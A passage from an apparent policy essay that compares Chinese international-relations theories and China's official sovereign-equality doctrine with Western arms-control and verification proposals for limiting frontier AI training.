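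On the present rivalry, Yan (2018) forecast a return to a world of two superpowers, with China as the junior one. In *Bipolar rivalry in the early digital age* (2020), he argued that digital technology had replaced ideology as the main driver of competition, and that cybersecurity was becoming the core of national security. He argued in China-US Focus in 2024 that neither side could win in the digital age by converting other countries to its political system.

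If the two governments are not fighting over ideology, they can agree on a safety rule without first agreeing about democracy. But if technology decides the contest, Yan's theory faces a difficulty. He asks the leading state to restrain itself, and restraint in AI means giving up some of what the two sides are competing for. A leader would do that only if it valued the support it gained more than the technical lead it lost.

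### Ren Xiao and coexistence among unlike states

The Shanghai scholars call their idea *gongsheng*, the Chinese word for biological symbiosis. Ren (2024), in *The Gongsheng School of International Relations*, traces it to Hu Shoujun, a sociologist at Fudan University who began applying the concept to society in 1998. Hu expected conflict and competition to continue even where there was harmony. He treated equality as the precondition, struggle and compromise as the method, and law as the boundary. Jin Yingzhong of the Shanghai Society of International Relations then applied the idea to world politics, and in 2013 papers by Ren and his Fudan colleague Su Changhe made it widely known in the field.

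Symbiosis theory starts from the fact that states differ in size, culture and political system. Its supporters think Western governments treat these differences as a problem and press other countries to become more like their own. Ren thinks states can benefit from the differences. He distinguishes surviving together, in which each side leaves the other alone, from growing together, in which each develops through its dealings with the other. The standard illustration of differentiated roles is an orchestra, which needs several kinds of instrument.

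Debray objected to Zhao that a world without nation-states would be like an orchestra, needing a conductor to keep everyone on the same score. Ren argues that states can keep the peace without a supreme authority if they stop demanding uniformity and stay in contact. He observes that a world government has never appeared and perhaps never will. Jin insists on the equal rights of sovereign nations. Symbiosis theory is therefore the least hierarchical of the three in its formal claims.

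Ren's historical example is more hierarchical. He describes a traditional East Asian order in which each country, big or small, had its own place, and smaller countries respected larger ones. He accepts that this order seems unequal "on the surface" but says it let countries coexist in harmony. Su adds that size matters much less when large and small states depend on each other. This is true only if they depend on each other about equally. A small country that rents most of its computing power from a large one is far more dependent than its supplier.

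Two scholars in Beijing criticised the theory in 2014. Xiong Lili argued that if people's social nature implies a cooperative international system, their individual nature equally implies a competitive one, so the real system must combine the two. Ren answered that symbiosis already presupposes individual interests. The answer is fair, but in giving it Ren conceded much of Xiong's point. Chen Xuefei objected that Ren and Su relied too heavily on ideas of power and exchange and ignored how the East Asian order formed between the Han and Tang dynasties. Ren rejected the first point as a misreading and granted that there is much to discuss about the second.

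### Hegemony, history and the missing route

The political scientist William Callahan made the best-known attack on tianxia in 2008, calling it "a new hegemony" that updates imperial China's hierarchical form of government (quoted in E-International Relations' *Re-Worlding China*). Debray is similarly suspicious. He asks what language a global constitution would be written in, which court would enforce it, who would choose the judges and where the capital would be. He argues that any federation needs a federator, and wonders whether a Chinese peace would simply replace the American one.

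Zhao calls the worry completely unfounded. He tells Debray that tianxia would have no place for a king because "the system itself is king", and he compares the centre to the Swiss government in Bern, whose president has so little power that some citizens cannot name the office-holder. He also argues that domination has become self-destructive now that countries can so easily hurt one another. The Asian Review of Books review of *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* confirms that Zhao gives China no special part in bringing tianxia about. This defends Zhao's intentions well but does not answer Debray's practical questions. Switzerland may have a weak president, but it is also a federation with courts, taxes and an army, and a vague constitution is easier for a strong state to capture.

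The essay in *Re-Worlding China* defends tianxia differently, proposing to detach it from China altogether and treat it as a habit of maintaining ties with strangers through ritual, gifts and concessions. On this reading, a state may obey an international rule as a gift to other members, and may stop obeying it when another relationship needs attention. The essay points out how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether China accepts the norm against nuclear proliferation or is only doing Washington a favour over North Korea. It would be just as hard to tell why China was complying with an AI agreement. Its behaviour would be the same under either motive until relations soured, and then only acceptance of the agreement's norms would give Beijing a reason to keep complying.

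Xu Jilin, a historian in Shanghai, has tried to save tianxia by removing its hierarchy. His "new tianxia" has no centre, and different civilisations come to share its values, so no single country spreads them. Ren (2025) recognises this "New Tianxiaism" as a branch of tianxia theory that favours equality and sharing. Ren's article, *A Chinese Theory of International Relations, on China's Own Terms*, appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. Xu's version is much less open to Callahan's charge, but it loses the supervising authority that was supposed to make tianxia stronger than the United Nations.

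All three theorists lean on Chinese history, and historians doubt parts of their accounts. Zhao credits the Zhou system with centuries of peace, but the Zhou kings lost effective control in 771 BC, and the states beneath them fought one another for most of the dynasty's nominal 800 years. He takes some of his institutional detail from the *Rites of Zhou*, which historians generally date to centuries after the dynasty's founding and read partly as describing an ideal.

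The larger dispute concerns the "tributary system", in which neighbouring rulers sent envoys with gifts to the Chinese emperor, acknowledged his superiority in a ceremony, and received titles and trade in return. In the twentieth century, the American historian John King Fairbank made this the standard picture of East Asian order. Later historians, such as Peter Perdue of Yale University, have questioned whether any such system existed. Chinese courts dealt with different neighbours in different ways, and the Qing dynasty signed a treaty with Russia in 1689 on nearly equal terms. Neighbours could perform the ceremony to gain trade and then do as they pleased. The order also rested partly on force. The Ming dynasty invaded Vietnam in 1406 and ruled it as a province for two decades.

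Ren agrees that the old term is misleading and proposes "gongsheng system" instead, to describe an order with several centres and overlapping ties. This answers the complaint that Fairbank put China at the centre of everything. It does less to address coercion, and it weakens the history as evidence for the theory, because a loose set of arrangements with many centres does not show that states will accept assigned roles. The safest conclusion is that unequal states in East Asia often found ceremonies that let them trade and avoid war, though they sometimes still fought.

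None of the three explains well how the new order would come about. Zhao describes a whirlpool, in which the benefits of membership draw outsiders in, but something at the centre has to start it, and the Zhou started theirs by winning a war. The symbiosis scholars expect globalisation and the spread of power among more countries to help, but they don't show how these would produce agreement on roles. Yan has the clearest mechanism, competition for followers, but he assumes that states already agree on what counts as moral conduct. They have no such agreement on AI, where one country may regard the free release of a powerful model as generosity to poorer countries and another may regard it as reckless.

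### Restraint, inspection and payment in an AI agreement

Yan's theory gives the firmest answer on who should restrain itself first. The leading state should, and that is the United States if Scott Bessent was right in May 2026 that China is substantially behind. Washington might, for example, submit its most capable models to an agreed safety test before asking Beijing to do so. A rising China would also have a reason to move early, because a challenger gains followers by behaving better than the incumbent. Zhao's principles point to simultaneous steps, since both sides have to gain together. Symbiosis theory does not set an order. Under it, each country could restrain itself where its own activities create the risk, so a country that trains frontier models would accept different duties from one that only uses them.

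The theories differ more about inspections. Zhao's world institution could inspect any country, including the strongest, because the danger affects all of humanity. He would find it hard to accept Washington and Beijing writing the rules for everyone else. In his 2009 essay he warned that the world would become disordered if any player were also the rule-maker. He was criticizing the United States, but the criticism applies equally to two countries making the rules together.

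Yan's leading state would have to open its own laboratories before it could credibly ask to inspect anyone else's, and it could punish a country that agreed to inspections and then refused them. Under symbiosis theory, an inspector would need the host country's consent, because no authority stands above sovereign states. The idea of differentiated roles suggests that a smaller country that both sides trusted, and that built no frontier models, could usefully specialise in testing and inspection.

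Confucian improvement also offers a way to decide which country should compensate the other. For example, a ceiling on the computing power used for training might reduce a shared danger, a benefit worth 2 to each country, but end the lagging country's chance to catch up, a loss of 3. The leader would gain 2 overall and the other country would lose 1, so the ceiling would fail Zhao's test. If the leader transferred something worth 1.5, perhaps access to chips for medical research, each country would gain 0.5 and the ceiling would pass. Any transfer worth between 1 and 2 would work, and the two governments would still have to bargain over the amount.

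Under the Zhou rule that contributions be proportional to production, the largest economies would pay most of the cost of a common AI safety body. In Yan's account, the leading state would pay more than its share because generosity increases its authority. In Ren's, countries would contribute according to their strengths, with some providing money and others engineers or electricity.

### Two states that both claim the senior role

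Hierarchy is easiest to defend when everyone agrees who leads. The United States has led for decades and still sees itself as the leader. Yan (2021) wrote that China believes its elevated status gives it the authority to play a new role in international affairs, and that it would challenge American hegemony where it has or can gain an advantage. Both countries could claim to lead in AI.

Zhao would give the role to neither Washington nor Beijing and would place the system above both. In the Zhou design, however, the centre had as many military divisions as the two largest members combined. No existing institution is nearly that strong relative to its members. Washington and Beijing, the states with the most to lose, would have to agree to create one by giving up some of their own strength.

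Under Yan's theory, the rivalry could in principle be useful, because two candidates for leadership might compete to look more responsible. Each might publish incident reports or accept tests to win over undecided countries. This could work for measures that are visible and require little sacrifice. For more demanding ones, each side may wait for the other to move first. Each may also use its claim to moral authority to reward its own followers and punish the other's, which would produce two blocs with two sets of safety rules. Yan offers no rule for deciding which claimant should give way.

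Symbiosis theory fits this case poorly because it requires complementary roles, and China and the United States are both trying to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In biology, species that live in exactly the same way tend to compete rather than help each other. The theory would fit better if the two countries specialised, but each government would probably see dependence on the other for advanced AI as a danger in itself.

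Chinese history includes an attempt to solve the problem without settling who ranked higher. In 1005 the Song dynasty made peace at Chanyuan with the Liao, a northern empire that had just invaded it. Both rulers called themselves emperor, a title that in principle only one man could hold, and the treaty let both keep it. They addressed each other as brothers. The Song, the richer state, paid silver and silk every year, described as help with military expenses rather than tribute, and both sides promised to build no new fortifications along the border. The wording spared each side's dignity, much as the two governments in September 2026 used different names for the same AI dialogue. The peace held for more than a century, until the Song joined a rising third power, the Jurchen, in attacking the Liao.

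## Sovereign equality: how official doctrine differs from the scholars

The Chanyuan treaty let two rulers both claim the highest rank. The Chinese government today denies that states have ranks at all, and its official doctrine bases international order on sovereign equality. This doctrine conflicts with the views of Zhao, who would place a world institution above states, and Yan, who expects a very strong state to lead. The disagreement is easy to miss because officials and scholars use many of the same words.

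### The official vocabulary

The broadest official phrase is the "community with a shared future for mankind", which Xi Jinping introduced in a speech in Moscow in 2013. It means that countries now depend on one another so much that none can be safe or prosperous alone. The Chinese word *mingyun*, translated here as "future", is closer to "destiny". According to E-International Relations' *Deciphering Xi Jinping's Community of Shared Future for Mankind*, official translators used "shared destiny" until 2015, then "shared future", although the Chinese phrase stayed the same. The article suggests that "destiny" might have sounded like an ambition to lead the world.

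*A Global Community of Shared Future*, a 2023 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, traces the foundations of this community to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, the Geneva Conventions, the United Nations Charter and the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. Westphalia is an odd foundation for a supposedly Chinese alternative, because it ended a European war, the Thirty Years' War, and scholars conventionally treat it as the start of the system of sovereign states, which Zhao wants to move beyond. The Five Principles, which China and India set out in 1954, are also mostly about sovereignty: respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, non-aggression, non-interference, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence.

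Four other texts apply these ideas to security, AI and global institutions. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which Peking University has posted in English, dates from February. Xi announced the foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) at a forum in Beijing that October, and China's ambassador to the United Nations forwarded it to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) came out at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and its *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) followed on 1 September.

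| Text | Sovereignty and equality | Non-interference | United Nations | Technology and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared future white paper | "All countries are equals" | China "does not interfere in the internal affairs of other countries" | at the "core" of the international system | against "technological blockades" |
| Global Security Initiative | states are "equal members of the international community" | internal affairs "brook no external interference" | "main platform for global security governance" | against "abusing unilateral sanctions" |
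| Global AI Governance Initiative | "equal rights to develop and use AI" | against using AI for "intervening in other countries' internal affairs" | home for talks on an AI institution | against "technological monopolies" |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | "respecting national sovereignty" | no mention | "the main channel" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Global Governance Initiative | "the foremost premise of global governance" | domestic affairs "free from external interference" | "the core platform" | against "discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements" |

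The two AI texts differ in tone. In 2023 the ministry complained about monopolies, coercion and exclusive groups. The 2025 plan makes none of these complaints and deals mostly with practical matters such as data quality, technical standards and energy use. The difference probably reflects the plan's purpose, which was to list projects, since the Global Governance Initiative repeated the complaint about exclusion five weeks later.

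Beijing's idea of equality goes beyond equal legal standing. In the September 2025 paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says every state has the right to "participate in, make decisions in and benefit from" global governance as an equal. Taken literally, this would give a country with no AI industry the same say over AI rules as the United States. United Nations members do not have an equal say, because China and four other states can each veto a Security Council resolution, even though every member has one vote in the General Assembly. Beijing wants more representation for developing countries on the Council but has not offered to give up its veto.

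The equality also applies to governments rather than people. *One and All*, a Stanford University Press book on Chinese sovereignty, says the language of a shared future rests on the absolute sovereignty of the state, with no role for civil society. That language allows for diversity between states but not within them. In its 2023 AI initiative, the ministry does welcome companies, research institutes and civil organisations as participants in governance, but it gives them no rights against their own governments.

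### Indivisible security

The Global Security Initiative adds the principle of indivisible security, under which no country should make itself safer at the expense of another. The governments that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 recognised the indivisibility of security in Europe, and Russia later used the idea to oppose NATO's enlargement. Xi gave it a prominent place in Chinese policy when he announced the initiative in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

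China's concept paper on the initiative lists four pairs that governments should not separate: individual and common security, traditional and non-traditional security, security rights and security obligations, and security and development. Traditional security concerns armies and territory, while non-traditional security covers dangers such as disease, terrorism and cyberattacks.

These pairs could support different positions on AI. The link between individual and common security counts equally against an American attempt to gain a lasting military advantage from AI and a Chinese laboratory whose carelessness endangers Americans. The link between rights and obligations could support a duty to warn other countries about a serious incident. The link between security and development supports China's complaint about chip controls, because it implies that restricting a country's technology threatens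 its safety. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, quote Xi as saying that failure to develop is "the greatest source of insecurity".

The principle of indivisible security protects only "legitimate and reasonable" security concerns, and somebody has to decide which concerns qualify. A commentary published by Peking University acknowledges that recognition in international politics is usually contentious. Washington says its chip controls answer a legitimate worry about the Chinese military, while Beijing says they threaten its legitimate development. Both can appeal to the principle, and it is hard to appoint a judge because, under sovereign equality, neither government has to accept one.

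### Comparison with the scholars

In June 2026 the Chinese government restated the whole doctrine in a white paper, the State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026). The table compares the scholars' ideas with this paper and the earlier texts.

| Scholars' idea | Appears | Absent | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationality (Qin) | partnerships instead of alliances; ASEAN's "comfort level" | the claim that relationships form a state's interests | norms that vary with the relationship |
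| Tianxia (Zhao) | humanity as one family; "great harmony under Heaven"; gains for all | the test that each party gains if and only if all others gain | a world institution above states |
| Humane authority (Yan) | major countries should "lead by example"; no double standards | a leading state's right to reward and punish others | a ranking of states by power |
| Symbiosis theory (Ren and others) | unlike states can coexist; "harmony without uniformity" | a general scheme of complementary roles | small countries deferring to large ones |

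Shared phrases do not prove that officials took them from the scholars, since both groups draw on the same classics. In the 2023 white paper, for example, the State Council Information Office cites the Confucian saying that anyone who wants to succeed must first help others to succeed. The saying is close to Zhao's Confucian improvement but predates it by some 2,500 years.

Official doctrine is furthest from tianxia. In *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven' (Tian-xia,天下)*, Zhao hopes for "a world/society instead of nation/states". In *Debating China's Future*, he also proposes world control over common spaces and resources, and lists energy, water and weapons of mass destruction among the things that countries now fight over. Dangerous AI would fit easily on that list. Beijing accepts no authority above states, not even the more limited "world sovereignty" of Zhao's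 later work. In its 2026 white paper, the State Council Information Office calls sovereign equality the "supreme norm" and argues that the present system needs reform, not replacement, so the paper's use of the phrase "great harmony under Heaven" does not show that the government has adopted Zhao's theory.

Qin's theory matches China's official practice more closely than its official principles. In the security concept paper, Beijing endorses the same ASEAN "comfort level" norm that Qin and Nordin praise. But Qin thinks the right norm depends on the relationship, whereas Beijing wants international law to apply "equally and uniformly". If Washington excused a dangerous release by a British AI company but punished a Chinese company for the same thing, Qin could explain this as ordinary relational conduct, while Chinese officials would call it a double standard.

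Officials share Yan's demand that powerful states obey the rules they want others to follow, but they disagree with him about how much power matters. According to the 2023 white paper, a country's status depends on its openness, vision and sense of responsibility rather than its power. Yan believes that moral conduct is necessary for leadership but is not enough without a strong economy and military (Kallio, 2026, *China's ancient statecraft and the future of the global order*). The official doctrine still ranks states to some degree, because although they have equal rights, the security paper gives major countries "particularly important responsibilities" for peace.

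### Equality as a principle and as a strategy

On one reading, the doctrine is a sincere defence of equality. Foreign powers forced unequal treaties on China in the nineteenth century, which gave its later governments good reason to value equal standing. The People's Republic has affirmed the Five Principles in its statements for more than 70 years, although it also backed communist insurgencies in Southeast Asia during the 1960s and 1970s.

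Defenders can also point to China's conduct. The 2023 white paper records that China has settled its land borders with 12 of its 14 neighbours (all but India and Bhutan) by negotiation, and its maritime boundary with Vietnam in the Beibu Bay. China's share of the UN regular budget rose from less than 1 percent in 2000 to more than 20 percent in 2025. Beijing Review (2025), a state magazine, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised the Global Governance Initiative as firmly grounded in multilateralism, and claims that this refutes the critics. His praise shows that the initiative's wording suits the United Nations. The border settlements are better evidence, because many of the neighbours were much weaker than China.

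The commitment could also be sincere because Beijing is afraid, since a government that expects others to shut it out would want rules against exclusion. Qiao-Franco and van Beek think outsiders notice Beijing's ambitions in AI but overlook its insecurities. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, with help from Japan and the Netherlands, and has organised like-minded governments around "democratic values".

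Critics think China's language of equality serves its own claim to leadership. India's World's *Harmony means hierarchy* argues that the altruistic phrases mask the party-state's interests. The official texts give this reading some support. In the 2026 white paper, Beijing rejects a "core-periphery" order but also writes that China has "led the Global South" and refers to its "leadership of global governance". The division of duties also suits China. In its September 2025 paper, the foreign ministry describes China as the biggest developing country, and it asks developed countries to provide more resources and developing countries to pull together and do their best. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) sees tension between Beijing's global ambitions and its financial restraint.

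Critics most often cite the South China Sea. In *All under Heaven? Rethinking Tianxia and Global Governance in 2025*, the Singaporean analyst Tang Meng Kit points out that Chinese patrols were sharply warning off Philippine vessels within weeks of Xi launching the Global Governance Initiative. Tang quotes a Southeast Asian diplomat who said that the initiative sometimes looks like "hegemonism in multilateral drag". Critics also recall that China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling in favour of the Philippines, even though China calls for international law to be applied equally. Beijing replies that the dispute is about territory, that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over it, and that the countries concerned should negotiate directly. Its defenders therefore see China as protecting its own sovereignty. Tang also notes that Vietnam has been reclaiming land in the same waters, which complicates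 the critics' case.

The two readings can both be true, because a rule against domination protects China from the United States and also attracts countries that resent American power. China's commitment to equality is most credible when it faces a stronger state, and the critics' best evidence comes from disputes in which China is stronger. Beijing is likely to insist on equality in negotiations with Washington under either reading. Which reading is right matters more to smaller countries, which would need to know whether Beijing would let them constrain Chinese AI companies.

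### Consent, standards and the right to develop AI

Sovereign equality does not rule out foreign inspectors, because a government that signs a treaty allowing inspections is exercising its sovereignty. The treaty could give inspectors a standing right of entry, or it could give the host the right to approve each visit. A host with that right could refuse a visit after a suspected breach, when the other side would most want to inspect. The official texts do not specify which arrangement to use, though a strict view of non-interference favours approval for each visit. Equality would also require American laboratories to open on the same terms as Chinese ones.

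In its 2023 initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". The phrase appears in a passage about developers' duties that doesn't specify who would do the reviewing. It would probably be domestic regulators, so the phrase may not signal support for international verification. In the 2025 plan, the ministry suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which could let countries accept each other's test results. Governments would have to trust each other's tests but would not have to admit inspectors. The ministry proposes these platforms as part of helping developing countries, not as a check between rivals.

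Official doctrine is firmer about how standards are made than about what they contain. The 2023 initiative requires decisions by consensus, and the September 2025 paper opposes rules made by "imposition". If Washington and its allies wrote a safety standard and then invited China to sign, Beijing would have grounds to refuse even if it agreed with the content. Two governments could write a standard for themselves, but they could not present it as binding on others. The 2025 plan favours established bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. China is one of the ITU's largest contributors, paying about $6.6 million a year. Qiao-Franco and van Beek observe that China seems to prefer the ITU because governments have a more central role there than in industry-led bodies. WAICO, founded in Shanghai in July 2026, gave Beijing another place to pursue AI rules.

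The equal right to develop AI raises the hardest problems for safety. In Chinese policy, this right includes practical access. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a national action plan from July 2026 that promises wider access to computing power and more open-source development. A safety agreement might need to restrict both, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once anyone can download it. The 2025 plan leaves some room for such restrictions, since it calls for the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology resources. The 2023 initiative also supports joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups. These groups have no claim to sovereign equality, so Beijing should accept controls on them more easily than limits on states.

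A limit on states would have to look equal and avoid preserving an existing lead. If both countries accepted the same ceiling on the computing power used for training, but American companies had already trained models above it, China could object that the ceiling protected a monopoly. A rule that let the two leading countries build frontier systems and forbade everyone else would directly contradict the doctrine. Yet Beijing's security concept paper supports the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China, and requires all other members to do without such weapons. Despite its doctrine, China has therefore defended an unequal treaty that limits the spread of a dangerous technology and gives China a privileged position.

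## Arms-control agreements: the Western model and its assumptions

Western proposals to limit AI are usually modeled on nuclear treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American-Soviet missile agreements. In 1961 the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to a pause in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. On this view, two governments that distrust each other and expect to keep competing can both gain from a limit, as long as each can tell whether the other is complying.

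### Five premises and a simple game

The proposals differ in detail, but most of them rely on the same reasoning:

1. Each rival would gain by secretly breaking an agreement that the other kept.
2. Neither rival can know the other's intentions.
3. An agreement should therefore limit capabilities that both sides can measure.
4. Each side must be able to check whether the other is complying.
5. A breach must carry a cost for the side that commits it.

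A game with illustrative payoffs shows how the premises fit together. Two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Players in the repeated dilemma learned at once when the other had cheated, but an arms-control negotiator can't count on that, so let *p* be the chance that monitoring detects a secret race. If it does, the other country races too and the cheat gets only 1. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*. Keeping the agreement yields 3, so restraint is at least as good as cheating when *p* is at least 0.5.

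An even chance of detection is enough only if monitors never accuse an innocent country and a cheat loses its whole advantage when caught. If a false alarm sets off a race with probability *q*, restraint is worth only 3 − 2*q*, and *p* must reach 0.5 + *q*/2. If a cheat who is caught keeps a head start worth *h*, *p* must reach 2/(4 − *h*). A head start worth 1 therefore raises the required chance of detection to two-thirds, and a head start worth 2 raises it to certainty. If the head start is worth more than 2, no monitoring can deter cheating without a further penalty.

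Mutual restraint is worth 2 more than mutual racing, so neither country should accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 2. Similarly, in Gan's fuller model, which counts money and other resources, an agreement can last only if deterring a breach costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the greater drawback of monitoring is often the risk to security, because the access that proves compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. They think this is why arms control is rare.

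### How the proposals would check compliance

Most proposals start with chips because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones, which are expensive and come from a few factories. The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips perform.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide verification into three tasks: locating the chips, confirming that they are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a model under test is the one its developer uses. Inspectors could do the first task with little technology, by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. For the second, each operator would keep a record of what its chips had done. Inspectors would rerun part of that work in a data centre both sides trusted,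 then check whether the records left enough chip time unaccounted for to hide a violation.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. They could still send text answers to users, but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Many of the more technical methods in the report need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, which makes the problem more political than technical.

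*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but the equipment needs much more development and testing, and until then a determined state could probably get around it. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a small group of engineers is already working on such technology.

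Having six layers helps because they are largely independent. If each had only a 20 percent chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it about 74 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁶), well above the game's threshold. But a secret data centre might escape the three layers that rely on equipment, because nobody would have installed any there. The other three would catch it about 49 percent of the time, just below the threshold. The 20 percent figure is invented, but the example illustrates why finding hidden sites matters so much.

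The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

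The draft also requires countries to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and place them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners of smaller clusters could therefore train modest models without supervision but would find it impractical to break the ban.

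AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal, *AI 2040*, presents its "Plan A" as a scenario. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms-control deal "at the most basic level". In Gan's summary, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. AI research also becomes public, so each side can see what the other's scientists are learning.

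Verification research is no longer exclusively Western. In November 2026, Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that another country could check. Its approaches rely on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues do not treat any of these approaches as ready for governments to adopt. They call for more research and testing, and for discussion with officials and industry.

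### Access to Chinese data centres, staff and chips

The proposals ask for different kinds of access, and each would require the United States to give China the same access in return.

| Proposal | Data centres | Staff | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | visits, chip counts and cameras | interviews and whistleblowers | tracking through the supply chain |
| Baker and colleagues | monitoring devices that both sides have vetted | interviews and whistleblowers | built-in security features or added monitors |
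| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | continuous on-site monitoring | interviews, embedded auditors and checks on employment | a register of clusters and monitoring of factories |
| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | audits, with training only in audited clusters | public research | declarations and counts |

The most important sites may be the hardest for inspectors to enter. The MIRI draft would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, and rely more on automated checks there. Neither government is likely to accept less protection for its secrets, but a government that wanted to hide a violation would have good reason to put it in a military facility. China has admitted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so access is possible in principle, though a leading AI laboratory holds commercial secrets that a chemical plant does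 not.

Getting information from staff would also be difficult. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreigners could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments offer whistleblowers asylum and money, which Beijing could easily see as recruiting spies. They also propose letting home governments oversee interviews with their researchers. This would protect researchers from abuse by foreign interviewers, but few people would accuse their own government with one of its officials listening.

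Verifying an agreement through security features inside chips requires trusting the companies that design them. If China's developers used Huawei chips and America's used Nvidia chips, each government would have to trust the other side's chipmaker. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for this method. American export controls probably make it harder, because they encourage China to build its own chips and give anyone holding smuggled chips a reason to hide them. Separate monitoring devices would avoid part of the problem if both sides could inspect them first.

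The MIRI draft also assumes that China would accept a special role for itself and the United States. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of where power lies. It would give China equal standing with the United States, but the council would set rules for all other countries, which conflicts with Beijing's doctrine of sovereign equality.

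### Gains from cheating and knowledge of intentions

Premise 1 holds only if a secret lead is worth having. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether it is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. They begin with a game in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1, because haste makes catastrophic accidents and war more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they doubt that a small lead would let one country dominate the other. The country behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it.

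With these payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that shows restraint. If the rival races, the country does better by racing too, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Verification would still be useful, but mainly to reassure each side that the other had not started racing. But a president who thinks that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world has a strong reason to cheat, even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right.

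Premise 2 is less controversial, but the distinction between intentions and capabilities is less useful for AI than it was for missiles. Engineers can calculate a missile's range from its design, but nobody can reliably predict an AI system's abilities before training it, which is why Scher and colleagues limit computing power instead of the abilities they fear. Intentions are also harder to infer from a violation, because private companies build most frontier AI. An illegal training run might mean that a government acted in bad faith, or only that one of its companies deceived it.

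### Counting and copying

The most prominent objection to premise 3 is that AI is the wrong kind of thing to count. NIPP, an American think tank that works on nuclear strategy, calls it a "category error" to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to a general-purpose technology (NIPP 2026). In its view, countries compete in AI through their industrial base, over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. The objection is strong against any attempt to count AI systems like warheads, but weaker against the main verification proposals, which count one of these inputs.

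A more serious problem is that training becomes more efficient each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold annually. After four years, results that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²², and 16 H100s could produce them in nine days. A limit on computation that worked when governments signed it would by then allow what it was meant to prevent. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, but inspectors cannot count ideas, so they would have to rely on interviews, job records, and the fact that relatively few people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that publishing methods for detecting such research could help people trying to evade detection.

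Developers might also spread a training run across many sites, and fast enough links could let several moderate-sized sites work as one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Secret training on ordinary computers is a more distant concern. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government might just manage to enlist 5 to 10 percent of the world's computers, but could not hide a project that large. If production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, however, Plan A might require limits on it or chips redesigned to prevent AI training.

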